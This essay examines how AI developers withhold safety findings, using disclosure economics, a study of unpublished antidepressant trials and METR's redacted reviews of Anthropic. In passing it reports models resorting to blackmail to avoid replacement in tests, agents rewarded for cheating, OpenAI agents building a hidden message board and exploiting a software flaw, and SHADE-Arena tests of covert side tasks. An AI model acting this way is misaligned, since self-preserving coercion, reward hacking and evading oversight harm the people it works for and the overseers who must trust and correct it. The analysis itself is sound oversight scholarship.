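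Secrecy about computing power also makes it harder to work out how fast AI is improving itself. METR judged that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's progress. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts it below 50%. The disagreement is about credit for the computers on which researchers run their experiments. Tadepalli uses a model in which

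progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45

where labour includes the work of AI systems. If AI doubles the labour and nothing else changes, progress is about 1.46 times as fast. If the company doubles its research computing as well, progress is twice as fast, and the extra computers deserve some of the credit. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to buy them, which is reasonable, but a published history of its research computing would be better evidence than an incentive.

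### Why companies withhold findings

Companies withhold findings because the findings are commercially valuable, could help someone do harm, or could lead to lawsuits or bad publicity, and because nobody has time to write them up. Lack of time may well account for most unpublished safety work. A lead researcher at Anthropic has described teams weighing how useful a paper would be against the effort of writing it, and a small or inconclusive result will often not seem worth the effort.

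A company can withhold a fact for more than one reason. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions in METR's assessment made the evaluators' work harder to check. He defended them by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. Anthropic says the whole industry should slow down, so it would see helping a rival go faster as a danger to the public as well as a loss of business. As with Meta's decision to close its models, outsiders can't tell how much each reason mattered.

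All four reasons could apply to what OpenAI knew in early July about its agents' message board. The agents had built the board in software that other companies also use, and they later exploited a previously unknown flaw in that software, so publishing the details before the flaw was fixed could have helped attackers. An account of what the agents were trying to do would have revealed something about how OpenAI trains and tests its models. It would also have embarrassed the company and given lawyers material to use against it, and writing it would have taken someone weeks of reading logs.

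How long a company can justify withholding a finding depends on its reason. The danger of describing a software flaw mostly ends once users have installed the fix, and a training method loses commercial value as rivals catch up. Embarrassment may never fade, but it gives the public no reason to accept secrecy. A company that is short of time could release its rough notes or let an outsider write the paper.

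Different reasons for withholding findings would also leave different gaps in the record. If lack of time were the only reason, flattering and unflattering results should go unpublished at about the same rate. The scientists who spoke to the Financial Times described more selective withholding at DeepMind. There is no comparable testimony about which results go unpublished at Anthropic, and the accounts from OpenAI are too varied to support a conclusion.

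### Findings that companies publish at a cost

Companies do publish some findings that hurt them. OpenAI voluntarily disclosed that its training had rewarded agents for cheating, and it conceded in its August report that earlier signals could have prompted it to respond sooner. In September 2026, Anthropic described how people had bypassed Claude's safeguards to carry out cyberattacks and surveillance and to work on weapons. Anthropic also gave METR access to a large amount of internal data, and METR then published criticism of the company's risk report.

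Most of these disclosures followed an event that had already attracted attention, or concerned harm that victims might have reported anyway. The blackmail test in the Claude 4 system card is better evidence of candour, because nobody outside Anthropic would otherwise have known about it. In June 2025, a month after that card, Anthropic published a study that tested 16 models from several developers in a similar invented scenario, which was designed to leave the model few other ways to avoid being replaced. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each resorted to blackmail in 96% of trials, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. By then, much of the press coverage had treated blackmail as peculiar to Claude, and a developer that had run the same test but not published the result would have avoided that coverage.

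## What can outsiders conclude from evidence they are not shown?

A developer that runs a blackmail test and keeps the result to itself avoids bad publicity only if readers don't guess what it found. Economists showed around 1980 that, under ideal conditions, readers would treat silence as a sign of a bad result, and nearly every company would publish to avoid that suspicion. Those conditions seldom hold for frontier AI, but knowing which one has failed helps a reader decide how much to infer from a missing result.

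### Why silence should count against a company

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines someone selling closed boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples, but only the seller knows how many. The seller can say nothing or be vague, but can't lie. If the seller writes "at least six" on the label, a buyer should conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have earned more by writing "at least seven". If there is no label, the buyer should conclude that the box is empty. Buyers will pay only for the fewest apples the label allows, so the seller may as well print the true number.

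The same reasoning applies to developers. In a simple model, their safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and customers pay according to the score they expect. If nobody publishes, customers assume every developer has the average score, 50. Developers above 50 then gain by publishing. Once they have, the silent ones average 25, so those between 25 and 50 publish too. The average among the silent falls to 12.5, then 6.25, and so on until only a developer that scores 0 has nothing to gain by publishing. Economists call this unravelling. It requires a law against lying but no duty to disclose, and Grossman shows that it happens even with a monopolist.

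Grossman assumes that disclosure is free and that anyone can later check what the seller disclosed. Buyers can check a diamond's weight, but they can't check a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer specialist in the world, because nobody knows exactly what "best" means. The claim "our model is safe" is just as hard to check. Buyers in Grossman's model treat a claim without backing as if the seller had said nothing, so a developer that announces a 99% refusal rate but withholds the questions should get no credit for it.

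A seller can offer a guarantee when its product's quality is hard to check. Buyers can't easily judge how well a manufacturer has built a car, but they can see when it breaks down, so a seller who won't fully cover breakdowns gives them reason to expect frequent ones. An AI developer could likewise promise to pay if its model deletes a customer's files. It couldn't credibly promise to pay for an epidemic its model helped cause, because that would cost more than the company is worth.

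Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result and states a further condition, that the buyer can tell when the seller has held something back, as if able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." Milgrom also considers a buyer who has time for only some of the data. The seller then reports the most favourable items, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported.

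This second version resembles a system card that reports a selection of tests. Suppose a developer runs 20 equally informative tests, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and publishes the best five. On average, those five will have a mean of about 86, and the lowest will be about 76. A reader who thinks there were only five tests will estimate the model's mean score at 86. A reader who knows there were 20 will expect the other 15 to lie between 0 and 76, with a mean of 38, and will correctly estimate the overall mean at 50. Disclosing the number of tests therefore helps readers a lot and reveals very little to rivals or attackers.

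### What a secret is worth

Unravelling stops early if publishing the evidence gives away a trade secret. The accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia added a cost of disclosure to the model in 1983, and Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, sets out a simplified version. A developer with score *x* that publishes ends up with *x* − *c*, where *c* is the cost of losing the secret, measured in the same units. A silent developer gets the average score of all the silent ones. If everyone below a threshold *t* stays silent, that average is *t*/2. A developer exactly at the threshold does equally well either way, so

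*t* − *c* = *t*/2, which gives *t* = 2*c*

| Cost of disclosure (*c*) | Who stays silent | Average score of the silent |
|---:|---|---:|
| 0 | Only a developer scoring 0 | 0 |
| 10 | Developers below 20 | 10 |
| 30 | Developers below 60 | 30 |
| 50 or more | Everyone | 50 |

The more a secret is worth, the less readers can learn from a developer's refusal to share it. If disclosure costs the developer 10, silence is strong evidence of a poor score. At a cost of 30, the silent group includes some developers that are better than average. At 50, readers learn nothing from silence, because they would have expected a score of 50 anyway.

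Developers therefore benefit if readers overestimate the value of their secrets. If readers believe the secrets are worth 30 when they are worth 10, they credit silent developers with 30. Every developer below 40 then does better by staying silent, and those developers actually average 20.

The model's threshold of 2*c* also depends on every customer caring about the score. If only a fraction *w* do, publishing brings the developer only that fraction of the benefit, and the threshold rises to 2*c*/*w*. If the cost is 10 and a quarter of customers care, developers scoring below 80 don't publish. This is a realistic worry for catastrophic risks, which give customers little reason to switch supplier.

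Smith mentions a common criticism that the model's cost doesn't depend on how good the news is. A developer with an outstanding safeguard may have more to lose from imitators than one with a mediocre safeguard. Suppose publishing is free for developers up to 80 but costs 60 for those above. Developers between about 43 and 80 will publish, while the best and the worst stay silent. Companies in a 1990 model by Alfred Wagenhofer similarly disclosed only moderate news. So a leading developer's silence can be harder to interpret than a middling one's.

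### When there may be nothing to hide

Managers also withhold information that would be of no use to a competitor. Dye's explanation, in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), is that some managers have no information and cannot prove that they have none, so managers with bad news can pass as uninformed.

Let *p* be the share of developers with no evidence about their own score, and let publishing be free. The silent group now mixes these developers, who average 50, with those hiding a low score. The threshold solves

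*p*(50 − *t*) = (1 − *p*)*t*²/200

*t* is about 41 if half the developers have no evidence, and about 24 if a tenth have none. It never reaches 50, because a developer with an above-average score would always rather disclose it than be grouped with the silent developers.

When a developer says nothing about tests of its main public product, a secret worth protecting is usually the better explanation, because the company has almost certainly tested whether the model refuses to help with weapons. Dye's explanation, that a silent company may have no information to disclose, fits some other gaps. Wan and colleagues found that companies were least open about their training data, their computing power, how people use their models after release, and the effects of that use. Every developer knows how much computing power it used and can choose whether to disclose it, but it may never have measured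 its model's effects on the world.

Models in internal use are even harder for outsiders to assess. *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was available inside the company for at least six weeks before the public announcement. During those weeks, outsiders couldn't conclude anything from the absence of test results because they didn't know the model existed.

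Neither explanation accounts for companies that publish bad news, as Smith says managers often do. These companies may want a reputation for being forthcoming, or they may fear a lawsuit if the news comes out later. Either motive could explain why the Claude 4 system card includes the blackmail test.

### Do people distrust silence enough?

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the unravelling argument in a laboratory. A sender saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and either reported it truthfully or said nothing. A receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was high. If both players reasoned as Grossman assumes, only a sender who saw a 1 would stay silent, and receivers would guess 1 when the sender said nothing.

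Senders reported the high numbers, as the theory predicts, but withheld low ones more often than predicted. Many receivers were not suspicious enough when senders reported nothing. On average, senders correctly anticipated how receivers would respond, and their expectations strongly predicted how much they withheld.

If receivers guessed 2.5 whenever a sender stayed silent, senders with a 1 or a 2 would do better by withholding their number. The average withheld number would then be 1.5, one point below the guess.

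Jin and colleagues found this excess of trust when players did not get repeated feedback, and readers of safety claims mostly don't get it either. They rarely learn what a company left out, and when they do, it may be months later. Professional analysts might be warier than players in a laboratory game, but the experiment gives companies little reason to fear that the public will assume the worst.

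### Seventy-four antidepressant trials

The laboratory experimenters knew every secret number, but outside the laboratory, researchers can rarely compare what a company published with everything it found. Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, made this comparison for 12 antidepressants that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved between 1987 and 2004. Companies have to register with the FDA every trial they intend to use to support an application, state in advance how they will measure success, and hand over the raw data afterwards, so they can't leave out a trial because it went badly.

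Turner and colleagues found 74 trials in the files, covering 12,564 patients, and searched for a journal article on each. When they found none, they wrote to the company. They compared each article with the FDA's own verdict, counting a trial as questionable if the FDA had judged it neither positive nor clearly negative:

| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as positive despite the verdict | Not published |
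|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| All | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

Someone reading only the journals would have found 51 trials, of which 48 (94%) appeared positive. The FDA judged 38 of 74 trials (51%) positive. In the 11 trials published as positive despite the FDA's contrary verdict, the result the researchers had originally chosen as the main one was not statistically significant. Nine of the articles left that result out, and the other two gave it less prominence than a more favourable one.

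The missing trials also made the drugs look stronger. Turner and colleagues measured each drug's advantage over a placebo in standard deviations, which allows comparison between trials that used different scales. The average advantage was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the complete FDA files. The published trials alone averaged 0.37 on the FDA's figures, so omitted trials account for roughly 0.06 of the gap and favourable reporting for the other 0.04.

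A reader who suspected exaggeration could not have applied a single correction to every drug, because the exaggeration ranged from 11% for one drug to 69% for another. Assuming that the unpublished trials showed no benefit would also have been wrong, because they showed an average advantage of 0.15, with a 95% range of 0.08 to 0.22. Readers also can't assume the companies were responsible for all of the exaggeration, because Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether companies had failed to submit the articles or journals had rejected them.

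Reporting later improved for newer antidepressants. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) found that all 15 positive trials and 7 of 15 negative ones were published with conclusions that matched the FDA's. Nobody could do the same study for AI models today, because no outside body holds a complete list of the safety tests developers have run.

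### Reading a gap in a system card

Outsiders can infer more from a missing result when developers are more likely to withhold bad results than good ones. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a model did badly on a test, and expects developers to withhold bad results 90% of the time. If developers withhold good results only 10% of the time, a missing result should raise the reader's estimate to 69%. If they withhold good results 80% of the time, the estimate should rise only to 22%.

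The first case applies to results that a company could share with little harm to itself, such as an overall refusal rate that it published for its previous model but left out for the new one. The second applies to the questions in a biological weapons test, which a careful developer would withhold whatever the score. Readers should therefore be more suspicious when a summary figure is missing than when the details behind it are. They should also be more suspicious when a company leaves out something its rivals publish, because the rivals have shown that the harm from publishing it is tolerable.

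Some laws now require companies to say when they have removed something. Such a rule would deal with Dye's problem, because readers would know that the evidence exists and the company could no longer pretend to have none. Readers still wouldn't know how valuable the secret was. In the model with scores from 0 to 100, a notice lowers readers' estimate to 10 if they believe disclosure would have harmed the company by 10 points, but leaves it at 50 if they believe the harm would have been 50. So readers learn much more from a notice that also gives a believable reason for the removal.

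A statement that nothing else important is missing is stronger than a notice, which a company can avoid by leaving the evidence out from the start. The statement is especially strong if it comes from someone who has seen the evidence. METR makes such a statement in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR says that, except where the report notes otherwise, no further redacted information from any of the four companies was important to its conclusions. This comes close to the assurance Milgrom's buyer needs, but METR can vouch only for information it knew about.

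### The incentive not to look

Requiring companies to disclose everything they find would address selective silence, but it can also discourage them from studying risks. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models firms that each decide whether to pay for a study of their product's risk. A study is worth more to a firm that can publish good results and withhold bad ones than to a firm that must disclose both, so fewer firms do studies when disclosure is mandatory.

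The scores from 0 to 100 give a rough idea of the size of the effect. When half the developers have evidence and disclosure is voluntary, readers credit a silent developer with about 41. A developer that tests itself can publish a score above 41 and hide a lower one, so it can expect about 59 on average. It will therefore pay up to 17 or so for the test. Under a duty that the government enforces perfectly, silence proves that a developer hasn't tested, and readers credit it with 50. A developer that tests must publish whatever it finds, which also averages 50. The test gains it nothing, so it won't pay for one. (In the full model, a firm can adjust its price to what it learns, so a study is still worth something under the duty.)

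Under the voluntary rule in this example, about 29% of developers publish a score, 21% hide one and 50% never test. Under the duty, no developer tests, so there are no scores to hide or publish. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either rule can be better for society, depending on whether the extra good news disclosed under the voluntary rule is worth more than the bad news it leaves hidden. The choice wouldn't matter if firms had to compensate people for all harm regardless of fault, because customers would no longer need to know the risk, but that solution has the same weakness as a guarantee against an epidemic.

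Economists disagree about how serious the problem is. Using an earlier model, Shavell's *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994) found that voluntary disclosure makes sellers investigate too much, and that a duty to disclose benefits society when it applies to sellers. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* reports that the case for this duty is weaker if owners already know more than buyers before they investigate, as AI developers surely do.

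These calculations leave out that a developer can fix the problems it finds, which gives it another reason to test. Whatever the disclosure rule, it will keep testing whether its model deletes customers' files, because customers would leave if the model did. The incentive not to look should be strongest where a search is likely to produce only embarrassment. For example, a company that must report every break-in by its agents has a reason not to search old test records for unnoticed ones. The law that caught DuPont created the same incentive, because a company that had never tested its pregnant workers' blood would have had no results to report.

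Governments can respond by requiring the tests as well as the results. Polinsky and Shavell agree that a duty to disclose would not harm testing if regulators could perfectly control what firms investigate, but regulators don't know enough to do that. American rules require bicycle manufacturers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one. Mattress manufacturers have to test whether a mattress resists a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether its smoke is poisonous. A list of compulsory AI tests would have similar gaps, and developers would not have to look for misbehaviour that nobody had thought of when the regulator wrote the list.

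## What can an evaluator establish when the evidence is redacted?

Readers who can't see a company's evidence can sometimes rely on someone who has seen it. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit, has reviewed several of Anthropic's safety claims with access to unpublished material. Its reviews are the best-documented test of this arrangement because METR usually states what kind of evidence it saw, what it had to leave out and whether the omissions affected its conclusions.

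### Which redactions matter?

In 2025 Anthropic published a pilot report on sabotage, meaning actions a model takes by itself that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 was very low but not negligible. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave the evaluators the redacted and unredacted texts and a draft critique by its own stress-testing team, and let them interview key employees.

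Anthropic asked METR to judge the redactions on four points: how much Anthropic had removed and of what kind, whether its stated reasons were right, whether it had balanced its own interests fairly against the public's, and whether any redaction was material. A material redaction hides something the report's conclusion depends on. METR worked from narrower wording, which covered only redactions that bore on its disagreements with Anthropic. Taken literally, that wording would exclude a redaction that hid the whole basis for a claim METR accepted.

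METR found the redactions justified on balance. They covered technical details such as how Anthropic filters its training data and how its models differ from one generation to the next. METR confirmed that Anthropic had marked each redaction where it occurred, which gave readers some assurance that there were no unmarked cuts.

METR named two redactions as material to its assessment. One was an estimate of how much the effective compute used in training had grown with Opus 4. (Effective compute is the amount of computation a developer would have needed to reach the same performance with a fixed set of algorithms.) The other was details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. Both matter because evidence about one model applies to another only if the two are alike. METR agreed that the conclusion covered Opus 4.1, but said it was relying on redacted information. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic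 added a note to the public report saying it had shared this evidence with METR. Readers therefore know that the evidence exists and that METR found it good enough, but they can't see it.

An evaluator can also help improve a report before anyone else reads it. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones, partly because Anthropic had addressed some of them. Readers benefit from those corrections whether or not they trust METR. But METR depended on Anthropic's answers to its questions, and it warned that its procedures would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review.

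### Five redactions and two dozen questions

Anthropic's next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, had five redacted passages. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, from March 2026, examines Anthropic's stated reasons, which were intellectual property for four passages and public safety for the fifth. METR thought one of the four was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and that Anthropic should also have cited operational security for the public-safety redaction. It judged that publishing any of the five would have had some downside for Anthropic and given the public little more information about the risk, although Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little downside. None of the redacted material had a large influence on METR's conclusions.

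The redactions removed almost nothing the public needed, but Anthropic had also answered more than two dozen questions privately, and METR did not assess whether the public report should have included each answer. Some of those answers changed METR's mind. For example, METR had objected that the report contained too little evidence on whether Anthropic's training tasks rewarded models for seeking power. Anthropic then shared more results from an automated scan of the tasks, and disclosed that the scan had failed on 4% of them and that staff had checked those by hand. METR downgraded its objection from significant to minor. It dropped another objection entirely after Anthropic explained why Opus 4.6 had become less likely to refuse work on AI safety research, but readers can't see that explanation.

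Anthropic had publicly reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model tries to complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. In another private answer, it told METR that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model's true performance was probably lower. This made METR slightly less worried about the model and slightly more worried about mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments. The report's five redactions alone would give a reader no reason to suspect any of this.

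METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but not negligible. It added that it would have been less confident without the publicly available evidence that people had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks with no major incident.

### A true conclusion in a weak report

An evaluator may agree with a company's conclusion and still find that the company has not shown it to be true. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. In a May 2026 review, METR agreed with the conclusion but did not think the report adequately supported it. METR would probably have disagreed if it had only the report's evidence. It agreed because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

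One of the report's main pieces of evidence was a survey of Anthropic's employees. METR criticised its sample size, framing and coarse answer options, and cited its own earlier research showing how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a negative one, though this probably matters less than the sample size. Suppose a company asks 16 employees whether a model could replace a researcher, and 15 say no while one doesn't answer. If the missing answer is counted as a no, the 95% range for the share of staff who think the model could replace a researcher extends up to about 19%. If it is left out, the range extends up to about 20%.

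METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the danger of AI greatly speeding up research before it can do all of the research itself. Any careful reader of the public report could have noticed this gap, but only someone with the responses could have found the miscount. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report, and published a second review to cover the changes.

METR's other large project that spring, its risk report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had different terms. The companies let METR test internal models, read the models' written reasoning and review unpublished evidence. METR wrote a private report for each company. The company could then decide what unpublished evidence METR could disclose, but it had no editorial control over the public report. If such an agreement also lets a company withdraw without an announcement, the public report will cover only the companies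 that were content to stay.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR wrote the assessment of Anthropic's AI-assisted research published on 5 November 2026, but Anthropic decided which unpublished facts it could include. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October and occupied the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

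METR called the access unprecedented, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes. METR received measurements from different stages of training, benchmark scores for internal models, Anthropic's analyses of how much AI was helping, and its forecasts for a future model. This was more than METR had expected, though Brinsa notes that Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models, so its evidence about them came from Anthropic's records and staff.

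Midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. According to Bot Mutiny, METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so Anthropic can't have been reacting to a bad one. But Anthropic knew the split all along, and could have stopped the check because the figure was unflattering or because it wanted to keep its spending plans from rivals. Outsiders know about the abandoned check only because METR disclosed it.

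### About twice the earlier pace

Most of the METR team judged that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks was probably about double its pace between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times that pace.

The main published evidence is a set of scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the scores had risen at 1.9 times their previous rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. As Brinsa explains, this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. When METR changed its assumptions about the distribution of task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

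The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two explanations: Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. The benchmarks are also becoming less informative because the newest models already get most of the answers right.

METR's estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration is subjective. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up, but thought that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher said hiring was probably the biggest cause, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share. In informal Slack polls, staff reported that the best internal model made them, on average, about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose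 evidence. A researcher who sets up an experiment 12 times faster may still wait just as long for it to run.

If the pace doubled, AI caused 80% of the increase, and the causes simply add together, then Anthropic would have reached about 1.2 times the old pace without AI. That means AI sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7.

### What METR could not describe

METR could disclose that Anthropic had used its right to redact, and whether the findings depended significantly on the missing material, which they did. It listed the important evidence in a table and said that the table and notes in the text covered every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed.

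The things METR saw but could not describe publicly included key intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic progress (the gains that come from better methods rather than more computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers can check the main findings to very different degrees:

| METR's finding | What a reader can check | What a reader has to trust |
|---|---|---|
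| Benchmark scores rose 1.9 times as fast | Whether the points on METR's chart fit that trend | Anthropic's scores and dates for its unreleased models |
| Overall progress was about twice as fast | Whether this is consistent with the benchmark result | How METR weighed the intermediate measures and estimates of algorithmic progress |
| AI caused about 80% of the acceleration | Remarks by staff and the informal polls | METR's judgment of unpublished evidence |
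| Faster growth in training compute was not the cause | Very little | METR's reading of Anthropic's computing data |
| No obvious bottleneck will prevent further acceleration over the next year | Very little | METR's analysis of bottlenecks and forecasts |

The last finding matters most for anyone planning ahead, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, cites it as one reason to take the assessment seriously. It is also among the hardest to check, because a specialist who knew of a bottleneck could not tell from the public version whether METR had missed it.

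METR's central estimate of "about twice" is close to the 1.9 that the benchmarks alone imply, so the redacted evidence doesn't seem to have changed it much. That evidence may have made METR more confident that Anthropic had sped up at all, since the alternative analyses went down to 1.1 and METR's own low figure was 1.3, although the two ranges don't mean quite the same thing. The redacted evidence probably matters more for determining what caused the acceleration and whether it will continue, but even someone who had all of it might still be unsure. METR reported that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain.

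Outsiders can infer some things from figures Anthropic has published. In July 2026, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Every economic model Kwa tried implied that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Anyone can examine the calculation, and others at METR disagree with it. It assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. If AI writes twice as many lines for the same job, the eightfold increase is really fourfold. The calculation also estimates researchers' output, which can double without doubling the pace of progress if the company doesn't have more computers for their experiments.

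### Two versions of "not yet"

Anthropic had already put its acceleration at "not yet by a factor of 2" in the public version of its August risk report, while the private version left open that it was higher. Anthropic published the report on 14 August, covering the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", Brinsa reports.

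METR's figure from the private version was 1.97, and the difference between that and 2 would be trivial if two were not a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets out the two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and it must be plausible that AI automation is the reason. If a company estimates its speed-up at 1.9 with a standard error of 0.3, for example, there is about a 37% chance that the true figure is above 2. Someone told only that the figure is below two would think the company had ruled this out. (Anthropic thought its own estimate more likely too high than too low, which would reduce the chance.)

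Anthropic's public statement also measured something slightly different from METR's headline figure. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic compared the pace of its research with what it would have been without AI. METR compared Anthropic's progress with an earlier period and used data that ran three months later. By the rough calculation above, a doubling of the overall pace would mean that AI sped up the work by a factor of 1.7, so METR's November estimate doesn't prove the August statement false. The stronger criticism is that Anthropic left its own doubts out of the public version. Its commercial reason for secrecy seems weak here, because knowing that Anthropic was unsure whether the speedup had passed a factor of two would hardly help a rival build a better model.

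Readers could also compare METR's public findings with the threshold. Cotra, who had not worked on METR's assessment or seen the unredacted version, concluded from the public text and Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had just told investors, in the filing for its planned share sale, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models.

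### Anthropic's defence

In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic argued for giving evaluators deep access as a substitute for publishing everything. It said that some safety-relevant information could help malicious people and that some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. The company said it had begun embedded evaluation, giving a METR team access like an employee's. It wanted evaluators to understand its systems nearly as well as it does and then share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public.

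Public officials have also had to rely on the conclusions. On 27 November the chair of the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote to Anthropic about the assessment and asked why parts of it were redacted. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepted that withholding this material makes METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

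The defence is convincing for some of the evidence. Estimates of algorithmic progress could show a rival which lines of research pay off, and an analysis of bottlenecks could show it where to spend money. Nobody outside Anthropic and METR can tell how much of the redacted material would help a rival in these ways. In 2025 METR said publicly that it found Anthropic's redactions justified on balance. This time, as Brinsa points out, it recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and noted that readers had to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal".

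### How far to trust METR

METR disclosed several reasons for caution about its own judgment. One member of the November team had been discussing a job at Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Bot Mutiny reports that METR also acknowledged it could lose future access to companies by criticising redactions. Any evaluator that needs an invitation faces that pressure, whether or not money is involved. METR has worked with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and has received access and free model use from them.

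Gyges (2026) answers the title question of *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* with a flat no. METR had written that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also considers METR too thinly staffed for the job, and notes that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has over it.

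The point about authority is hard to answer, since Anthropic dropped the computing check and METR could only report that it had. The evidence on bias is mixed. METR publicly said that the February report didn't support its conclusion, criticized the August wording and disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the best evidence. An evaluator that wanted only to please its host would have left these out. But the published criticisms can't show whether METR softened others.

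It is hard to say whether METR's main finding went against Anthropic's interests. Faster progress brings the company closer to its own safety threshold and to stricter scrutiny. But it also supports the chief executive's public argument that the industry should slow down, and it may appeal to investors just before a share sale. Anthropic's agreement with the finding is therefore weak evidence that METR got it right.

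### Companies with nothing to redact

Ranking companies by how little they redact would favor those that admit no evaluator. If one company shows an evaluator 100 pieces of evidence and redacts 60 of them from the published report, the public learns about the other 40 and can complain about the redactions. A second company that admits no evaluator would rank higher because it redacted nothing, even though the public learns nothing from it and sees no redaction notice that would draw attention to this.

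News coverage can penalise disclosure in the same way, as it did with the blackmail test. The August risk report led to a headline about 133 million conversations between Anthropic's models and contractors that took place without filters against biological weapons running. The Next Web dates this gap from May 2025 to April 2026. The company also raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned models from very low to low, and revealed an internal model it had no plans to release.

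In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz writes that the 186-page document moderately improved his opinion of Anthropic. He had expected mistakes at least as bad, and had not expected the company to admit to all of them. His improved opinion depended on Anthropic not "silently omitting the worst of it". METR had read the private version, so it could test that condition for the section on automated research, where it found the missing sentence about a factor of two.

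## Who decides what outside evaluators may see and publish?

METR could compare the private and public versions of Anthropic's August report only because Anthropic had agreed to show it both. An evaluator's access, and its freedom to describe what it saw, come from a contract with the company it is evaluating. Suppose a developer's filter misses 20% of disguised requests for help with weapons. Eight terms of the contract affect whether the public will hear about it:

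| Contract term | How it could keep the 20% from the public |
|---|---|
| Scope of access | The evaluator may test the product only with blunt requests |
| Right to refuse requests | The company declines to share its logs of what the filter missed |
| Review before publication | The company holds up the report until it has replaced the model |
| Redaction | The report says that the filter missed "some" requests |
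| Right to call a redaction material | Without this right, the evaluator can't say that its conclusion depended on the missing number |
| Payment | An evaluator that wants next year's fee describes 20% as acceptable |
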